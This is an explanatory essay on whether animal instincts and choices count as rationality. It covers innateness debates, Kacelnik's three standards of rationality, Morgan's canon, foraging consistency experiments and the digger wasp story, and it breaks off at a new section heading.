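# Do the innate abilities of animals count as rationality?

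## Instinct, learning, reasoning and the meanings of rationality

Philosophers and researchers of animal behaviour both ask whether animals other than humans believe or do things for good reasons, and whether their untaught skills amount to a kind of reason. Desert ants, for example, walk straight home after a winding search for food, and honeybees signal to their nestmates where flowers are. Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all held that rationality sets humans apart. Melis and Monsó (2023) report in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that most philosophers still think so, or at least think that human rationality is of a different kind. But comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, often call animal behaviour rational without much hesitation. The two groups disagree partly about animals and partly about what "rational" means.

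Jays belong to the crow family, and many of them store food to eat later, which biologists call caching. Bossema (1979) described how the European jay pushes an acorn into the ground, hammers it down and covers it. In *Forget Forgetfulness*, Laura Erickson recalls that the blue jays she raised by hand hid acorns, peanuts and the occasional Lego brick around her house. We can imagine a young, hand-raised jay that has never watched another jay, yet neatly buries its first nut in a patch of soil.

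A jay's ability to bury nuts raises three separate questions. The first is where the ability came from. The jay may have learned it, or any healthy jay may grow up able to do it. The second is how it works. The jay may have the winter in mind, or the sight of a nut beside loose soil may simply trigger the movements. The third is what standard to judge it by, since burying nuts may help a jay survive whether or not the jay has any reason for doing it. People often confuse these questions and take "instinctive" to mean mechanical and "learned" to mean intelligent, even though a child can learn a multiplication table by rote and recite it without reasoning.

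### The quarrel over innateness

An instinct is a largely innate pattern of behaviour, or disposition to behave, that the members of a species share. The main difficulty is the word "innate". In everyday use it means something like inborn or unlearned, and for a while scientists were not much more exact. *The Attributes of Instinct*, a paper written after the worst of the dispute had passed, notes that ethologists (biologists who study animal behaviour) had never formally defined instinct or set criteria for telling it from learning. They had listed properties they thought typical of it.

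The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought instinctive patterns were rigid. According to Ingo Brigandt's *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he held that experience does not modify them as an animal grows up, and that flexible or intelligent behaviour does not even evolve from them. Almost nobody else at the time thought this. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked the theory in 1953 in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior*.

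Lehrman criticised isolation experiments, in which researchers rear an animal away from others of its kind and conclude that any behaviour it still performs is innate. He pointed out that such an animal can still learn from gravity, light, food and its own body, so the experiment shows only that the behaviour doesn't require the experience the animal missed. He drew on Zing-Yang Kuo's observations of chick embryos. The heartbeat rocks the embryo's head, and later the embryo nods, opens and shuts its bill and swallows fluid. Kuo thought these movements were the beginnings of pecking, which seems instinctive because newly hatched chicks do it without practice. Whether or not Kuo was right, Lehrman objected that calling a behaviour "innate" discourages people from finding out how it develops.

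Lehrman also cited rats that Bernard Riess had reared in cages with nothing to pick up or carry. When Riess later gave them nesting material, they built no proper nests. But he had moved them to an unfamiliar cage, where rats explore before they do much else, so their failure may not show that nest building is learned. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a colleague of Lorenz's, tested inexperienced females in their home cages. They made the building movements, though sometimes in a poor order, such as making wall-shaping movements while the material still lay flat. The rats apparently needed practice only to combine the movements, not to make them.

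Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, answered that two independent processes fit behaviour to the world: evolution over many generations and modification during an animal's own life. A chick embryo may need warmth and a beating heart to develop a peck, but nothing in the egg carries information about grain. The peck suits grain because ancestors that pecked well left more chicks. This seems right as an account of why the peck suits grain, but it does not refute Lehrman's point about development.

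Philosophers have since tried to find a meaning of "innate" that scientists could use. Paul Griffiths argued in *What Is Innateness?* (2002) that the ordinary notion combines three ideas: that the environment makes little difference to a trait, that the trait is typical of the species, and that it is part of how the creature is meant to be. A trait can fit one of these ideas without fitting the others. For example, people everywhere believe that water quenches thirst, but everyone learns it. Griffiths would drop the word "innate" because a researcher who uses it after establishing one of the three invites readers to assume the other two.

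Richard Samuels, in *Nativism in Cognitive Science*, from the same year, kept the concept of innateness but narrowed its use. On his account, a mental structure is innate if the mind acquires it in the normal course of development and no psychological process, such as learning or perception, explains how. Biology has to explain it instead. This account handles Lehrman's chick well, since warmth and heartbeats can contribute to development without being a kind of learning. The condition about normal development rules out odd cases, such as knowledge of Latin acquired from a pill, which would not be learned but which nobody would call innate.

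In *Innateness and the Sciences*, Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson (2006) examined more than two dozen candidate definitions of innateness and found none wholly satisfactory. The better ones pick out different properties, and nobody has shown that those properties usually occur together. For comparing animals, it is enough to call an ability innate if it develops reliably without the animal learning it from experience of the thing concerned. The jay with its first nut has had plenty of experience with perches, food and its own bill, but none with burying nuts.

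Innate and learned abilities, in this sense, often appear in the same behaviour. New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, describe studies in which hand-raised crows began making movements like those of adult tool use about a week after they first left the nest, and made more of them each week. Crows that watched their human foster parents use tools spent longer handling tools themselves, and watching also affected which objects they chose. The two main studies had only four crows each, but young wild crows also try out their parents' discarded tools between the ages of two and six months. Crows seem to have an untaught urge to poke things with sticks, but they need practice to use them skilfully.

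Many animals also have innate dispositions to learn particular things. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick, then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had fallen ill avoided the flavour but paid little attention to the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Rats are innately disposed to connect sickness with taste, and pain with sights and sounds. Halina argues in *Kinds of Intelligence* that innate starting points and simple learning support flexible behaviour in complicated ways, and that it is a mistake to sort animals into intelligent ones and mechanical ones.

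### Learning, reasoning and deliberation

In associative learning, repeated experience leads an animal to link one event with another, or a situation with a response. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to expect food when the bell rings. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often.

Such learning can produce behavior that looks very clever. In the 1970s, Halina recounts, American arcades began to keep chickens that played tic-tac-toe against customers and seldom lost. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose training methods lay behind the act, played one at a conference and lost. A Las Vegas casino operator suggested a $100,000 prize for anyone who could win. A computer chose the moves. The chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed, and it got a few grains of food at the end of the game.

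Reasoning means reaching a new belief or decision by combining pieces of information in a way that supports it. Halina gives the example of a raven that finds food hanging from a branch on a long string. The bird studies it for a minute, then pulls up a length of string with her beak, holds it down with her foot and pulls again, repeating this until she reaches the food. If she worked out beforehand that pulling and holding would bring the food up, she reasoned. But each pull also brings the food visibly closer, and that might be reward enough to keep her pulling without having worked anything out, so we can't tell from her success alone whether she reasoned.

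An agent who deliberates considers options before choosing one, or the grounds for a belief before accepting it. In Melis and Monsó's example, Sherlock Holmes goes carefully through the evidence and concludes that the butler is guilty. Most human reasoning is much less thorough. Someone who sees dark clouds and picks up an umbrella has combined two or three pieces of information, probably without pausing over any of them.

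Some animal behaviour may be neither reflex nor reasoning. To describe it, philosophers use the idea of a representation, an internal state that stands for something, such as a direction or a place, and can be wrong about it. On the usual picture of the human mind, a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. The philosopher Ruth Millikan suggests that many animals, and perhaps all except humans, get by with "pushmi-pullyu representations". As Danón (2026) explains in *Animal Thought*, these both register how things are and direct the animal's response, with no inference in between. A jay might have one that amounts to "nut here, bury it". If the nut were actually a pebble, the representation would be wrong, even though the jay had not reasoned about what to do. Whether this counts as thinking depends partly on how the word is used. Danón finds that some writers apply "thought"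 to very simple mental processes, while others reserve it for creatures that can evaluate and correct their own thoughts.

### Kacelnik's three standards

A belief or action is called rational when it is held to meet some standard. Blaisdell's encyclopedia entry *Rationality* (2018) gives two standards: being rational means reasoning based on logic, but rational behaviour can also mean optimal behaviour. A creature could easily meet one standard and not the other. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three standards in his chapter *Meanings of Rationality* (2006) and labelled them after the disciplines that use them: PP-rationality for philosophy and psychology, E-rationality for economics and B-rationality for biology. Plainer names are process, economic and biological rationality.

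Process rationality is believing or acting on the basis of appropriate reasons, whatever the outcome. A doctor who reads the symptoms carefully and diagnoses a common disease has judged rationally even if the patient turns out to have a rare one. Betting on a number because it seems lucky is irrational in this sense, even if the bet wins. Savanah (2015), who asks whether rats can reason, takes Kacelnik's label to mean conscious, inferential reasoning. This is a stricter definition, because an animal might respond to good reasons without being conscious of doing so.

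An agent is economically rational if its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising a single quantity, which economists call utility. When outcomes are uncertain, it maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, if a bird can choose between one seed for certain and an even chance of four seeds or none, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 seeds on average, so a bird that maximises its average number of seeds will gamble. Consistency also imposes conditions such as transitivity, which requires an animal that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The animal need not calculate anything, and the definition does not restrict which quantity it maximises.

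Biological rationality means behaving so as to maximise inclusive fitness, the success of one's genes in oneself and in relatives who carry copies of them. According to a rule formulated by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sister gains more than two as a result. Animals don't have to know this, because selection shaped their behaviour over earlier generations. That behaviour therefore suits the conditions in which those generations lived. For example, a moth circling a lamp is following tendencies that served moths well enough before there were lamps.

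Process rationality depends on how an animal arrives at its choice, while economic and biological rationality depend on the choices themselves and their results. Kacelnik stressed this contrast and pointed out that an animal can meet one standard and fail another. In *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer discuss an example from Kacelnik and two colleagues. Some animals occasionally take an option that yields less energy, and in doing so keep track of whether their surroundings have changed. Their choices look intransitive, which is an economic fault, but still benefit them. Conversely, an addict who efficiently maximises his intake of a drug counts as economically rational, as Melis and Monsó point out, but does little to promote his biological fitness. Burying nuts probably serves the jay's genes very well, and could do so even if the bird had no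 reason for burying them.

### What the animal itself perceives and wants

Melis and Monsó think the economic and biological standards are too broad to settle the old dispute about humans and animals. A digestive system meets the economic standard because it handles its inputs efficiently, but philosophers who denied reason to animals were not disputing that kind of efficiency. Plants meet the biological standard because they have been very successful in evolution. Even a thermostat qualifies under a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which treats behaviour as open to rational assessment whenever describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is useful. We can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer.

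Those philosophers had in mind something at the personal level, the level of what an individual perceives, wants and believes. The individual may be an animal, despite the name. Melis and Monsó use the example of catching a ball. A personal explanation of why a woman caught it is that she saw it coming and wanted to catch it. A sub-personal explanation describes how nerves made a particular muscle in her forearm tighten. The muscle would have tightened in the same way if she had only been pretending to catch a ball. A supra-personal explanation is that natural selection gave her the capacity to move like that. All three can be true of a single catch, but only the personal explanation treats it as something she chose to do.

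Biologists draw a similar distinction. Melissa Bateson (2010) separates the proximate mechanisms by which animals choose from the ultimate, evolutionary explanations of why they choose as they do. This doesn't match the philosophers' levels exactly, because a proximate cause can be a hormone or a belief, and Melis and Monsó complain that research on primate grief, for example, mixes the two.

Evolution explains why there are birds that bury nuts, and nerves and muscles explain each stab of the jay's bill. Process rationality is involved only if what the jay perceives and wants also helps to explain why it buries this nut now.

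At the personal level, an animal may respond to reasons unreflectively or reflectively. Unreflective responsiveness is changing a belief or action as the evidence changes, without assessing the evidence as evidence, as when a gazelle about to drink hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. Reflective responsiveness, which is more demanding, is assessing whether one's evidence supports one's beliefs and revising them accordingly. Philosophers who reserve reason for humans generally require the reflective kind. Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, thought this overintellectualised the mind. She argued that an animal can have reasons of its own that hold only within a particular context, so long as it can make mistakes there, and that it need not be able to apply them in every other part of its life.

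### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published the rule that an animal's action should not be attributed to a higher mental process if a lower one could explain it. Observers of animals have long used this rule, known as Morgan's canon, to choose between explanations.

Morgan's own example was a fox terrier pup called Tony, who got out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony seemed to know what he was doing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) gives two other possible explanations. He may have lifted the latch just because it was the sort of thing he could lift, with no idea that the gate would open. Or he may have come to associate the latch with the street, and pushed at it without understanding how it worked. Under the canon, we should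 prefer these explanations until someone finds evidence against them.

Some such caution is reasonable because people readily attribute minds to things. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of moving geometric shapes, and the volunteers described the shapes' actions as though they were those of characters in a story.

The main objection to the canon is that simplicity does not make an explanation more likely to be true, since natural selection does not favour minds for being easy to describe. Different kinds of simplicity also conflict. When chimpanzees compete for food, they take account of what a rival can see. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call hold that the simplest explanation is that chimpanzees understand seeing, since otherwise they must have learned a separate rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk hold that the simplest explanation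 is that chimpanzees only read behaviour, since a creature that reads minds has to read behaviour too. The first pair minimises the number of learned rules and the second the number of abilities, and the canon gives no way of choosing between them.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defends the preference for associative explanations differently. Associative learning is widespread in the animal kingdom, so explanations that appeal to it are more likely from the outset. This argument is sounder because it rests on a fact about animals. But it doesn't make it harmless to deny an animal a characteristically human capacity that it has, an error Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call anthropectomy. They see no reason to fear this error less than the error of attributing such a capacity to an animal that lacks it.

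The canon is probably most useful as a reminder to write down the duller explanations and then look for a test that distinguishes between them. For example, someone could have screwed Tony's latch to a solid stretch of fence. If Tony merely associated the latch with the street, he would probably have pushed at it there too, but if he understood that it held the gate shut, he would have had no reason to.

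## Starlings, hummingbirds and pea plants that choose well or inconsistently

Optimal foraging theory treats an animal looking for food as though it were maximising some quantity, usually the rate at which it gains energy. Biologists use that rate as a stand-in for fitness, because an animal that feeds well generally leaves more young. They can then judge its choices by their results, without settling whether it reasoned about them, and by this standard starlings do very well.

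### Walking and flying for food

Starlings can look for food by walking, which uses little energy but brings in food slowly, or by flying, which brings it in quickly but uses a lot of energy. Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, measured how much walking a starling would accept in place of a given amount of flying. They set the flying needed for one food reward at 11 levels. At each level, they adjusted the walking needed for a reward until the birds no longer preferred either option, a method called titration. If a bird kept choosing to walk, they made it walk further, and if it kept choosing to fly, they let it walk less.

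The researchers compared these indifference points with what the birds would have done if they were maximising each of three quantities. The gross rate is the energy in the food divided by the time it takes to get. The net rate is the energy in the food minus the energy the bird spends, divided by the same time. Efficiency is the energy gained divided by the energy spent, regardless of time.

A little algebra shows how far apart these are. Suppose a reward contains S units of energy. Walking to it takes w seconds and costs m_w units per second, while flying to it takes f seconds and costs m_f units per second. The net rate from walking is (S − m_w × w)/w, or S/w − m_w. In the same way, the net rate from flying is S/f − m_f. A bird that maximises its net rate will be indifferent when the two are equal:

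S/w − m_w = S/f − m_f

Dividing by S and rearranging gives the walking time that is worth as much as the flight:

w = 1/(1/f + (m_w − m_f)/S)

For example, let the reward be worth 100 units, the flight take 10 seconds, walking cost 1 unit per second and flying cost 5. Then 1/w is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the bird should accept about 16.7 seconds of walking. Either way, it makes a profit of 5 units per second. If it maximised its gross rate, the energy costs would drop out and it would accept only 10 seconds of walking, the same as the flight. If it maximised efficiency, it would accept 50 seconds, because walking costs a fifth as much per second. With the same illustrative costs, other flights give these walking times:

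| Flying time | Gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s | 6.3 s | 25 s |
| 10 s | 10 s | 16.7 s | 50 s |
| 15 s | 15 s | 37.5 s | 75 s |

This is why it helps to test many flying times. The walking time a bird should accept rises in proportion to the flying time if the bird is maximizing gross rate or efficiency, but it rises faster and faster if the bird is maximizing net rate, because a long flight uses up most of the energy in the reward.

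The net rate fitted the starlings' choices closely, and much better than the other two quantities did. To choose this way, a starling only needs some method, innate or learned, that gives nearly the same answers as the formula.

However, the birds spent only part of the available time foraging. A bird that was only maximising its energy gain would not have rested while there was more food to collect, and none of the three quantities explains why these birds did. Bautista and colleagues suggested that predators might be the reason. Foraging may be more dangerous than resting, while walking and flying for food may be about equally dangerous, so danger would affect whether a bird forages but not how. Alternatively, the birds may have been responding to an artificial feature of the experiment, in which each reward always took the same effort.

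### Transitivity and regularity

An animal that maximises a single quantity should have transitive preferences, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) sets out the money pump, an argument economists often use to defend transitivity. Suppose someone owns B, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She would pay a merchant a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She would then own B again and have less money.

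Animals seldom make the same choice every time, so biologists work with the proportion of times they choose each option. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of transitivity. An animal violates the weak form if it usually takes A over B and B over C, but usually takes C over A. It violates the strong form if its preference for A over C is weaker than the stronger of the other two preferences. To satisfy the strong form, a bee that takes A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must take A over C at least 80% of the time.

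Another condition, regularity, is that adding an option should never increase the share of choices that go to an existing one. If a diner orders fish on 40% of her visits when the menu offers fish and chicken, adding soup to the menu should not raise that share to 60%.

Hummingbirds break this condition. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered birds three types of artificial flower that each held 30 microlitres of sugar solution on average. One type always held the same amount, another varied a little and the third varied a lot. The birds avoided risk when they had two types to choose from, but preferred the slightly variable flowers when they had all three. According to Bateson and colleagues, all four birds that Hurly tested in both situations chose the slightly variable flowers a greater share of the time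 when there were three types.

Bateson and colleagues then tested whether a decoy would affect the choices of 16 wild hummingbirds. They offered the birds a large flower, with 45 microlitres of 30% sugar solution, and a sweet flower, with 15 microlitres of 40% solution. In another part of the experiment, they added a decoy with 10 microlitres of 35% solution. The decoy had less solution than the sweet flower and was less sweet, but it was sweeter than the large flower. A decoy like this tends to push people towards the option that is better than it in every way, an effect researchers have found with baked beans, beer and batteries.

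The best-supported explanation is that people compare ranks. Without the decoy, each flower ranks first in one respect and second in the other. With the decoy, the large flower falls to third for sweetness, while the sweet flower stays second for volume. Someone who adds up the ranks will therefore choose the sweet flower more often, but the hummingbirds shifted towards the large one. Seven of the 16 violated regularity, six of them by choosing the large flower a larger share of the time when the decoy was present. Hummingbirds apparently don't add up ranks as people seem to, but the value they put on a flower did seem to depend on what else was available.

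Sharoni Shafir (1994) gave honeybees pairs of options that differed in two respects, and Bateson and colleagues report that the bees' choices violated both the weak and the strong forms of transitivity. A simple rule of thumb can have this effect. Imagine a bee that takes the sweeter of two flowers if the difference is more than five percentage points of sugar, and otherwise takes the shallower one. Flower A has 30% sugar and is 2 millimetres deep, B has 35% and is 4 millimetres deep, and C has 40% and is 6 millimetres deep. The bee takes A over B and B over C because the differences in sugar are small enough that it chooses by depth, but it takes C over A because C is ten points sweeter.

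Even an organism with no brain can be inconsistent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that spreads out in a mat and sends tendrils towards food. Slime moulds avoid light, and Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) offered them oatmeal of different strengths in the dark or in the light. In one test, Discover reports, the slime moulds showed no preference between two of the foods until the researchers added a poorer third. The split between the original two then became about 80% to 20%. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* likens this to an option looking better beside two worse ones.

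The way the slime mould grows may explain this without any comparison of values. *Physarum* builds tubes to the food it finds, and flow through a tube strengthens it. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes how this process lets a small early lead grow until the organism commits to one source, even when several are identical. Ants that recruit nestmates one at a time have much weaker feedback, and their preferences stay stable as the number of options grows.

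The same species can choose consistently in one test but not in another. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports consistent choices even when the amounts of food vary. With three particular odours at particular doses, however, the worm prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* traces this inconsistency to how the odours interact inside individual nerve cells. When Bateson (2002) gave starlings rewards that varied by different amounts, the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, although the strength of their preferences still depended on how many options they had. Hemingway (2021) also lists decoy effects in frogs and fish, but notes that researchers still understand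 little about the conditions that produce them.

### Choices that depend on hunger

Some of these animals may have been consistent. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a circle, but nobody would call her irrational, because her appetite changed between choices. Something similar can happen in animal experiments. A researcher can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to find out by trying them. If one set of options is richer than another, the animal will be better fed by the time it makes the choices the researcher wants to compare.

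They tested this idea on starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter wait, with the same ratio of food to waiting time. Each bird also encountered two decoys, one at a time. Both decoys gave little food for the time spent waiting, but one provided much more food over a session than the other.

When the researchers replaced the decoys with the extra food they would have provided, the birds favoured the larger, slower meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Six other birds had the decoys and no correction for food intake. Their preferences tended to shift in the same direction, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For another six, the researchers used extra food to cancel out the difference in food between the decoys, and they found no shift. Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect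 of the decoys themselves, but the results without decoys show that a difference in hunger is enough to change a starling's preferences.

This could also explain why the hummingbirds shifted their preference towards the large flower, which gave them the most energy for their time. The decoy gave them the least, so visiting it would have left them hungrier and perhaps keener on the richest flower. Schuck-Paim and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the behaviour of some grey jays that had to reach into tubes for raisins. The jays were more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins if they had previously collected about 25 than if they had collected about 62. The experimenter had attributed this to a bias in how the jays compared options, but the jays with smaller stores may have had more to gain by taking a risk.

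Hurly and Oseen's result is harder to explain this way. All of their flowers held the same amount on average, so adding a third type should not have made the birds much hungrier. Hunger probably doesn't explain the slime moulds' choices either, since the researchers had starved the ones that changed their preference. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim their explanation covers every case.

Hunger may also affect how consistent an animal is. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey called Ada who, when she was full, sometimes preferred one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A full monkey loses little by choosing badly, so she may have little reason to choose carefully.

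### When inconsistency pays

Natural selection can even favour inconsistent choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) made a mathematical model of an animal trying to survive the winter. It has three ways of looking for food, which offer equally nourishing food but differ in the chance of finding any and the risk of meeting a predator. As Veit explains, the animal's best strategy for survival includes intransitive choices when its reserves are neither very high nor very low. The animal will have to choose again tomorrow, so an option it turns down today still matters. For example, it can take a safe but unreliable option now if a dangerous but more reliable one will still be there should it run short of food.

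McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can also break the rules of consistency, because options may disappear or return. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a small developer who has two months and renovates one house at a time. House A would take one month and make her £10,000, and house B would take two months and make her £15,000. Both will go to other buyers if she doesn't buy now, so she should buy B. If there is also a house C, which would take one month, make her £12,000 and still be for sale next month, she should buy A now and C afterwards, for a total of £22,000. Adding C makes her switch from B to A, which violates regularity, even though each choice makes her the most money she can get from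 the houses available.

Veit concludes that we should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice. This also answers the money pump argument. An animal with a good strategy for the winter may make intransitive choices along the way, but nobody in the wild offers it the trades that would exploit them. This doesn't show that the honeybees or hummingbirds were following such a strategy. The models show that inconsistency can be beneficial under certain conditions, and someone would still have to show that those conditions hold for a particular animal.

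### Whether the standard is testable

A biologist could defend almost any choice by appealing to hunger, danger or the future. If an animal seems inconsistent, the biologist can always suppose that its condition changed or that it was avoiding a danger nobody measured. For instance, predators might explain why the starlings rested, but this is only a guess until someone tests it.

Risk raises a similar problem. Bacon, Hurly and Healy (2010), in *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions of foraging rufous hummingbirds*, describe the usual prediction. An animal that is getting enough energy should prefer a constant reward, while one that is running short should prefer a variable reward with the same average, because the constant reward won't save it but a lucky draw might. Yet *Risk Sensitivity* (Cognition in the Wild, 2015) found that hummingbirds avoided risk more when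 rewards were poor. Biologists can explain this too. A bird that has just enough to stay alive should play safe, because bad luck would kill it, while a bird that almost has enough to breed should gamble. If poor rewards can justify both gambling and playing safe, the general idea that animals maximise their fitness doesn't predict which an animal will do.

Economists can make sense of seemingly inconsistent choices by changing what they assume someone is maximising. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Melis and Monsó mention an experiment in which chimpanzees accepted whatever they were offered, as they should if they only wanted food. People often refuse a small share, which is a mistake if they only want money, but not if they also care about fairness.

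A more specific claim can still turn out to be false. The starlings' choices counted against the claims that they maximise gross rate or efficiency. The hunger explanation would have been weakened if the birds' preferences had kept shifting after the researchers evened out their food. So we can test whether an animal maximises a particular quantity under particular conditions, as long as we specify both beforehand. The general claim that animals behave so as to maximise their fitness is much harder to test, and is more useful as a source of specific hypotheses than as a hypothesis itself.

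### Peas, slime moulds and the breadth of the standard

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh reported in 2016 that pea plants respond to risk. They grew plants whose roots were divided between two pots. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, a paper on an earlier pea experiment, describes how to produce such plants by removing the tip of a seedling's first root so that two equal roots develop. In the risk experiment, one pot had a steady supply of nutrients and the other had a fluctuating supply with the same average. The plants grew more root in the steady pot when the average was high and more in the fluctuating pot when it was low.

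This matches the usual prediction about risk. Suppose a plant needs 6 units of nutrients to set seed. If the steady pot provides 4 and the fluctuating pot provides either 0 or 8, only the fluctuating pot gives the plant a chance of setting seed. If the steady pot provides 10 and the fluctuating pot provides either 0 or 20, the plant gains nothing by taking the risk. A pea that grows its roots accordingly behaves in a biologically rational way, even though it has no nervous system.

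Slime moulds can choose well too, despite their inconsistency. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment that offered them 11 foods, each with a different ratio of protein to carbohydrate and none with the ratio that suits them best. The slime moulds spread themselves over several foods in a combination that came close to that ratio. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, found that slime moulds can also compare two options by sampling them repeatedly. The test was a version of a problem that psychologists use to study how people and animals learn which of two slot machines pays better.

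If peas are rational, the claim that only humans are rational is trivially false. Melis and Monsó reject the biological standard for the dispute about humans and other animals, but they call it perfectly respectable for some theoretical purposes. Veit goes further and denies that there is one true theory of rationality. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a jay with intransitive preferences is irrational without saying which concept of rationality we mean and what we want it for.

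Biologists have good reason to want a broad standard, because it lets them compare a bird, a worm and a plant using the same test. For example, some psychologists explain people's inconsistent choices by regret or overconfidence. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that if animals that presumably feel neither make the same kinds of choices under the same conditions, it may be better to look for an explanation that covers both people and animals.

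This breadth becomes a problem when we want to know whether an animal had a reason for what it did. A starling that chose the better way to get food may have walked because it saw how far away the food was and wanted it, whereas nobody thinks that a pea plant wants nutrients in that sense. If being rational simply meant doing the right thing, this difference would not affect whether either of them was rational.

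## The digger wasp, the standard example of blind instinct

Philosophers have often used digger wasps to argue that an animal can provide well for its young without understanding anything. A female digs a burrow, paralyses an insect with her sting, puts it in the burrow and lays an egg on it, so that the larva will have fresh meat when it hatches. Although she seems to be planning ahead, in a famous story an experimenter uses a simple trick to make her repeat one step over and over. Many readers have concluded that her instinct is rigid, and that she therefore has no reasons for what she does.

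### The story and what philosophers made of it

The wasp in the story belongs to the genus *Sphex* and hunts crickets. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow again. If the experimenter moves the cricket again, she repeats the procedure. According to the story, one experimenter did this forty times and always got the same result.

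Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the version of the wasp story that most philosophers know to a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines, stored instructions that a computer runs when it receives certain inputs. In 1982 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in a magazine column. He coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, which he thought was the opposite of how people feel about their own minds.

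Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years. In 1973 it was his example of behaviour that we can explain mechanically, without mentioning beliefs or desires. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to examine a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. The philosopher Christopher von Bülow describes this as the fear that there might be beings who could manipulate us as easily as a biologist manipulates the wasp.

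### What the experimenters found

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original experiment in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went down alone every time. The other wasps he tested in that colony behaved the same way, as did the next generation at the same site. But in a colony some distance away, a wasp went down alone only two or three times before she seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that went down alone every time.

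Fabre treated the wasps that kept repeating the routine as normal and the others as exceptions. Keijzer points out that he gave no grounds for this, though it suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who accepted evolution, thought that wasps' behaviour varied in almost every respect. They repeated the test on a wasp of a species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day she went back inside four times before dragging the grasshopper straight in, and on the last day she went back seven times. She could evidently break the routine, but she didn't get quicker at breaking it with practice.

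Wooldridge's source was probably *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. It describes Fabre's forty trials and then, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' different result. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams, and he also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

Gerard Baerends (1941) studied a species of *Ammophila*, a genus of digger wasps that mostly hunt caterpillars, and could make a wasp repeat the routine up to twenty times before she pulled the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner (1959) also got up to twenty repeats from that species, but no more than three or four from *Ammophila sabulosa*. He tested one wasp from a third species, which repeated the routine fifteen times and then came up so fast that she grabbed the caterpillar before he could move it.

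Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985, using 31 wasps of the species the Peckhams had tested. She marked 16 positions around each burrow, at four distances of up to 8 centimetres in four directions, including the place where the wasp had left her prey. Brockmann put the prey in the other 15 positions in random order, and finally in the wasp's own place. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times, and pulled the prey in only when it was where they had left it. Ten pulled it in from one of the other positions. Five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested 14 of the wasps, four again went back inside every time, and five pulled the prey in from one of the other positions.

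Excluding the wasps that gave up or didn't finish, 12 of 22 kept repeating the routine up to the test's limit. The repetition is therefore too common to dismiss as a mistake of Fabre's, but not all *Sphex* wasps behave this way.

### Why a wasp might check again

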